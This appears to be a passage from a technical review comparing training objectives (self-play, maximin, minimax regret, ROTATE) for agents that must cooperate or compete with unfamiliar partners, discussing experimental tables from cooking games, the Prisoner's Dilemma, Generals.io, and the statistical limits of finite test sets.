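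Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, compared self-play with training against fixed opponents for a four-billion-parameter language model. Scores run from 0, the worst result observed, to 100, the best possible in theory. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a search program scored 88 at that game when moving first, and the self-play model scored 75, but one of the two test opponents was the same search program. In Connect Four, which neither model had trained on, the fixed-opponent model scored 20 when moving first and the self-play model scored 31. In a cooperative card game, the fixed-opponent model scored 12 and the self-play model 30. Results in two poker games were mixed.

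A model trained on Kuhn poker against an equilibrium player did almost as well at Kuhn poker as its self-play counterpart, but scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues conclude that policies need the changing opponents of self-play to generalise. But their test mainly measures transfer to new games, not to new opponents in a familiar game. Scoring zero in every other game, including the cooperative ones, suggests that the model broke down generally. An equilibrium player is also a poor training opponent, because many different policies score equally well against it.

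These results are consistent with the Paint Wars collapse. A single fixed program gives the learner less variety than an opponent that keeps improving, so self-play can be the better choice even though both offer limited variety. The Big 2 runs may also have been too short for forgetting to matter. The Paint Wars agent still looked healthy two-thirds of the way through its run. Patwa expects that training against past versions might help in longer runs.

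### Partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues tested the objectives themselves on teamwork, using a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. The learners trained with nine simple partners, such as tit-for-tat and a constant defector, and then met 512 new partners that behaved much like those nine.

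| Learner | Average: training | Average: new | Minimum: training | Minimum: new | Largest regret: training | Largest regret: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.26 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Uniform mix of partners | 8.54 | 8.07 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 6.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 10.19 | 9.65 |
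| Random moves | 7.40 | 7.47 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

In training, each objective did best on the measure it optimizes. The uniform mix gave the highest average, maximin the highest minimum and minimax regret the lowest worst-case regret. With new partners, maximin still had the highest minimum and minimax regret the lowest worst-case regret, but maximin also had a higher average than the uniform mix. Self-play did worse than choosing moves at random in every column.

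The maximin learner's minimum and regret didn't change, but they are weak evidence of how it handles new partners, since both figures come from its game against a copy of itself. The two copies defect in all three rounds and earn 3 each, while cooperation would have earned them 12.

The new partners were also easier in one respect. All but one of the nine training partners follow deterministic rules, and adding noise to a constant defector can only make it more cooperative. This probably explains why the other learners' minimum scores rose. The uniform-mix learner, for example, plays roughly "cooperate until the partner defects", which earns 0, 1 and 1 against a constant defector, the same total as its minimum in training.

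### Partners in the kitchen

The second test used Melting Pot's Collaborative Cooking, in which two chefs with a limited view of a small kitchen make tomato soup together. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners in groups of two, three and five. The partners differed in how much they cared about each other's rewards and how strongly they disliked losses. Ten more partners, trained the same way with a different random seed, were used for testing. The learners also played Melting Pot's own test scenarios, whose partners other researchers had built. The table gives averages over three training runs in each of two kitchens.

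| Learner | Ten unseen partners: average | Minimum | Largest regret | Melting Pot scenarios: average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Uniform mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
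| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

With the unseen partners, maximin and minimax regret had almost the same minimum, about twice that of uniform training and ten times that of self-play. Maximin's advantage over uniform training is fairly clear, but minimax regret's is uncertain because its minimum varied so much between runs. The maximin learner's minimum fell by about 70%, from 225 with its training partners, so the guarantee from training didn't carry over to new partners produced in the same way.

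In training, minimax regret did best on its own measure, worst-case regret, at 231 compared with 266 for maximin. It was also slightly ahead with the ten unseen partners, though that difference is within the margin of error. On the Melting Pot scenarios, however, maximin's worst-case regret was 69 points lower.

No theorem rules this out, because minimax regret is optimal only for the partners it trained with. But the uniform-mix learner's results point to incomplete training as a more specific explanation. That learner maximises its average with an equal mix of the training partners, so if training were exact, no other learner could average higher with them. It averaged 210, while minimax regret averaged 232 and maximin 267. Training therefore stopped well short of the optimum, and the table reflects how quickly each procedure learned as well as its objective.

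Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the mix of partners during training works as a curriculum. In one kitchen, the uniform-mix learner made almost no progress with at least one partner, while the robust procedures kept returning to difficult partners. A learner that cooks better overall will have less regret with every partner, since the best-response scores don't depend on the learner. On the Melting Pot scenarios, maximin's average was 67 points higher than minimax regret's, nearly the same as the difference between their worst regrets.

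Their other explanation is that the regret learner used poor benchmarks. They estimated each best response with 10 million training steps but trained the learners for 40 million. If a partner's benchmark is too low, the regret learner gives that partner too little weight in training. Maximin needs no benchmark. These results are a good practical reason to try maximin when best responses take a lot of compute to estimate, but weak evidence that it is the better objective. A fairer comparison would continue training until the uniform-mix learner had the highest average with its own partners.

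### ROTATE and unfamiliar teammates

ROTATE trains new teammates to expose the learner's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested it in six cooperative tasks. One is a foraging game and the other five are kitchens from Overcooked, the game on which Collaborative Cooking is based. Each task had 9 to 13 test teammates. Some were hand-written, and the rest came from independent training runs or from BRDiv, a method that generates teammates with different best responses.

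The experiments compared ROTATE with six other methods given the same amount of training. Two of them, BRDiv and CoMeDi, generate varied teammates. PAIRED trains the learner alongside a teammate that maximises the learner's regret, and Minimax Return creates teammates that minimise the learner's payoff. The averages below are percentages of food eaten in foraging and points in the kitchens. The last two columns give the score with the worst teammate, as a fraction of what a best response to that teammate would earn.

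| Task | ROTATE: average | Best other method: average | ROTATE: worst teammate | Best other method: worst teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 (CoMeDi) | 0.79 | 0.78 (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 (CoMeDi) | 0.34 | 0.28 (Minimax Return) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 (Minimax Return) | 0.56 | 0.64 (Minimax Return) |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 (PAIRED) | 0.39 | 0.38 (PAIRED) |
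| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 (CoMeDi) | 0.42 | 0.33 (PAIRED) |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 (CoMeDi) | 0.47 | 0.43 (BRDiv) |

ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. It also had the highest worst-case score in those five, but the differences in foraging, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination are within the margin of error. In four of the kitchens, it still earned less than half of what was possible with its worst teammate.

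The exception is Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef has a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make a dish. This layout suits Minimax Return because a learner that expects no help can still do very well. Learning to expect no help is useless when the players need each other. Minimax Return collected only 19% of the food in foraging and scored 36 points in Forced Coordination.

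Minimax Return and Villin and colleagues' maximin learner both maximise the lowest payoff, but Minimax Return did badly in most of these tasks, while the maximin learner did best in its own tests. The results differed because the maximin learner had a fixed set of partners that had learned to cook, whereas Minimax Return could create partners that would not help. The choice of partner set can therefore matter more than whether the objective uses payoff or regret.

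Wang and colleagues used a five-round sabotage game to examine how uncooperative the generated teammates become. Two players each choose H, T or S. Matching on H or T earns 1 and choosing different letters earns 0, but if either chooses S, the team loses 1 and the game ends. When the objective was regret alone, teammates learned to sabotage in many situations. Rewarding them for being competent from the start of the game reduced this, but even at the highest reward weight tested, they chose S with an average probability of 0.21. Rewarding competence in the situations that arise when they play with the learner reduced that probability to zero.

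The benefit was less consistent in the six larger tasks, where rewarding competence only from the start of the game closed part of the gap between plain regret and ROTATE in four. More cooperative training teammates weren't always better. In Counter Circuit, the learner's training score kept rising as the competence reward increased, but its score with the test teammates was highest at an intermediate reward.

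The mix of test teammates also affects how the methods compare. CoMeDi nearly matched ROTATE in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination mainly because it did well with the independently trained teammates. Fictitious Co-Play was strongest with these teammates, probably because it trains its learner with teammates made in much the same way. A test with more independently trained teammates would have favoured both CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play.

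Wang and colleagues also paired the agents with models that imitate recorded human players. ROTATE had the highest average score in two of the five kitchens and was close to the highest in the other three. Its lowest score was 61% of what two copies of the human model achieved together, while CoMeDi fell to 43% in one kitchen and Minimax Return to 25% in another. The human models copy how people played with earlier partners, so they can't show how a person would adjust to ROTATE.

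### Public games against people

A much larger test matched an agent against people in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent, which trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, without a population of past opponents or any human games. Its developers then froze the policy and entered it on the public ladder for two months.

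The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 70% of its games against the highest-rated human players, those rated 100 and above, and 88% against those rated below 80. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player.

The developers didn't choose or design these opponents, who could also learn from one game to the next, so the result is strong evidence that plain self-play can produce an agent that does well on average against strangers in a two-player zero-sum game. It also shows that the collapse seen in Paint Wars isn't inevitable.

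One possible reason is that the developers deployed a running average of the network's weights instead of its latest version. They think averaging may preserve skills against opponents that the learner no longer meets in training. After the early stages of training, the averaged network beat the latest version by a mean of 65 Elo points, but games between two versions of the same agent don't test that explanation.

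OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games when OpenAI opened it to the public in April 2019. It had trained partly against past versions of itself and with hand-designed rewards. In 2026, Samuel Sokota and colleagues trained a single learner to superhuman play in the board game Stratego, using a regularised policy-gradient method.

Public games are a weaker test of the worst case because the opponents are self-selected, and most are trying to win the current game rather than find a lasting weakness. Generals.io players have half a second per move, so even those who suspect a flaw have little time to work out how to exploit it. About a quarter of the agent's rated games against people were with the same two players. The best of them still won 26% of games, but the total doesn't show whether that player was improving against the agent.

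The KataGo bot that Kellin Pelrine learned to beat was also top-ranked on a public server.

### How much a finite test can show

A single failure with a held-out partner exposes a weakness, but an agent that succeeds with every partner tested may still have one. Suppose an agent fails with 5% of the partners it might meet. If researchers pick ten test partners at random, there is about a 60% chance that the agent will succeed with all of them. They would need 59 partners to bring that chance below 5%, and ROTATE's largest test set had 13.

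This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test partners are a random sample of the ones the agent will meet later. None of these studies with test programs had such a sample. Villin and colleagues used 512 test partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but all of them were close to the nine in training. Patwa wrote all three of the Big 2 test programs, and programs based on a different idea of good strategy might have led to a different ranking of the agents.

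Test partners built by other researchers are a partial remedy. In the cooking experiment, the five learners ranked in the same order by minimum score on both test sets, but the scores themselves depended on who had built the partners. The maximin learner's minimum was 66 with one set and 225 with the other. Such tests are therefore a better guide to which training method to use than to how badly the resulting agent might do with its next partner.
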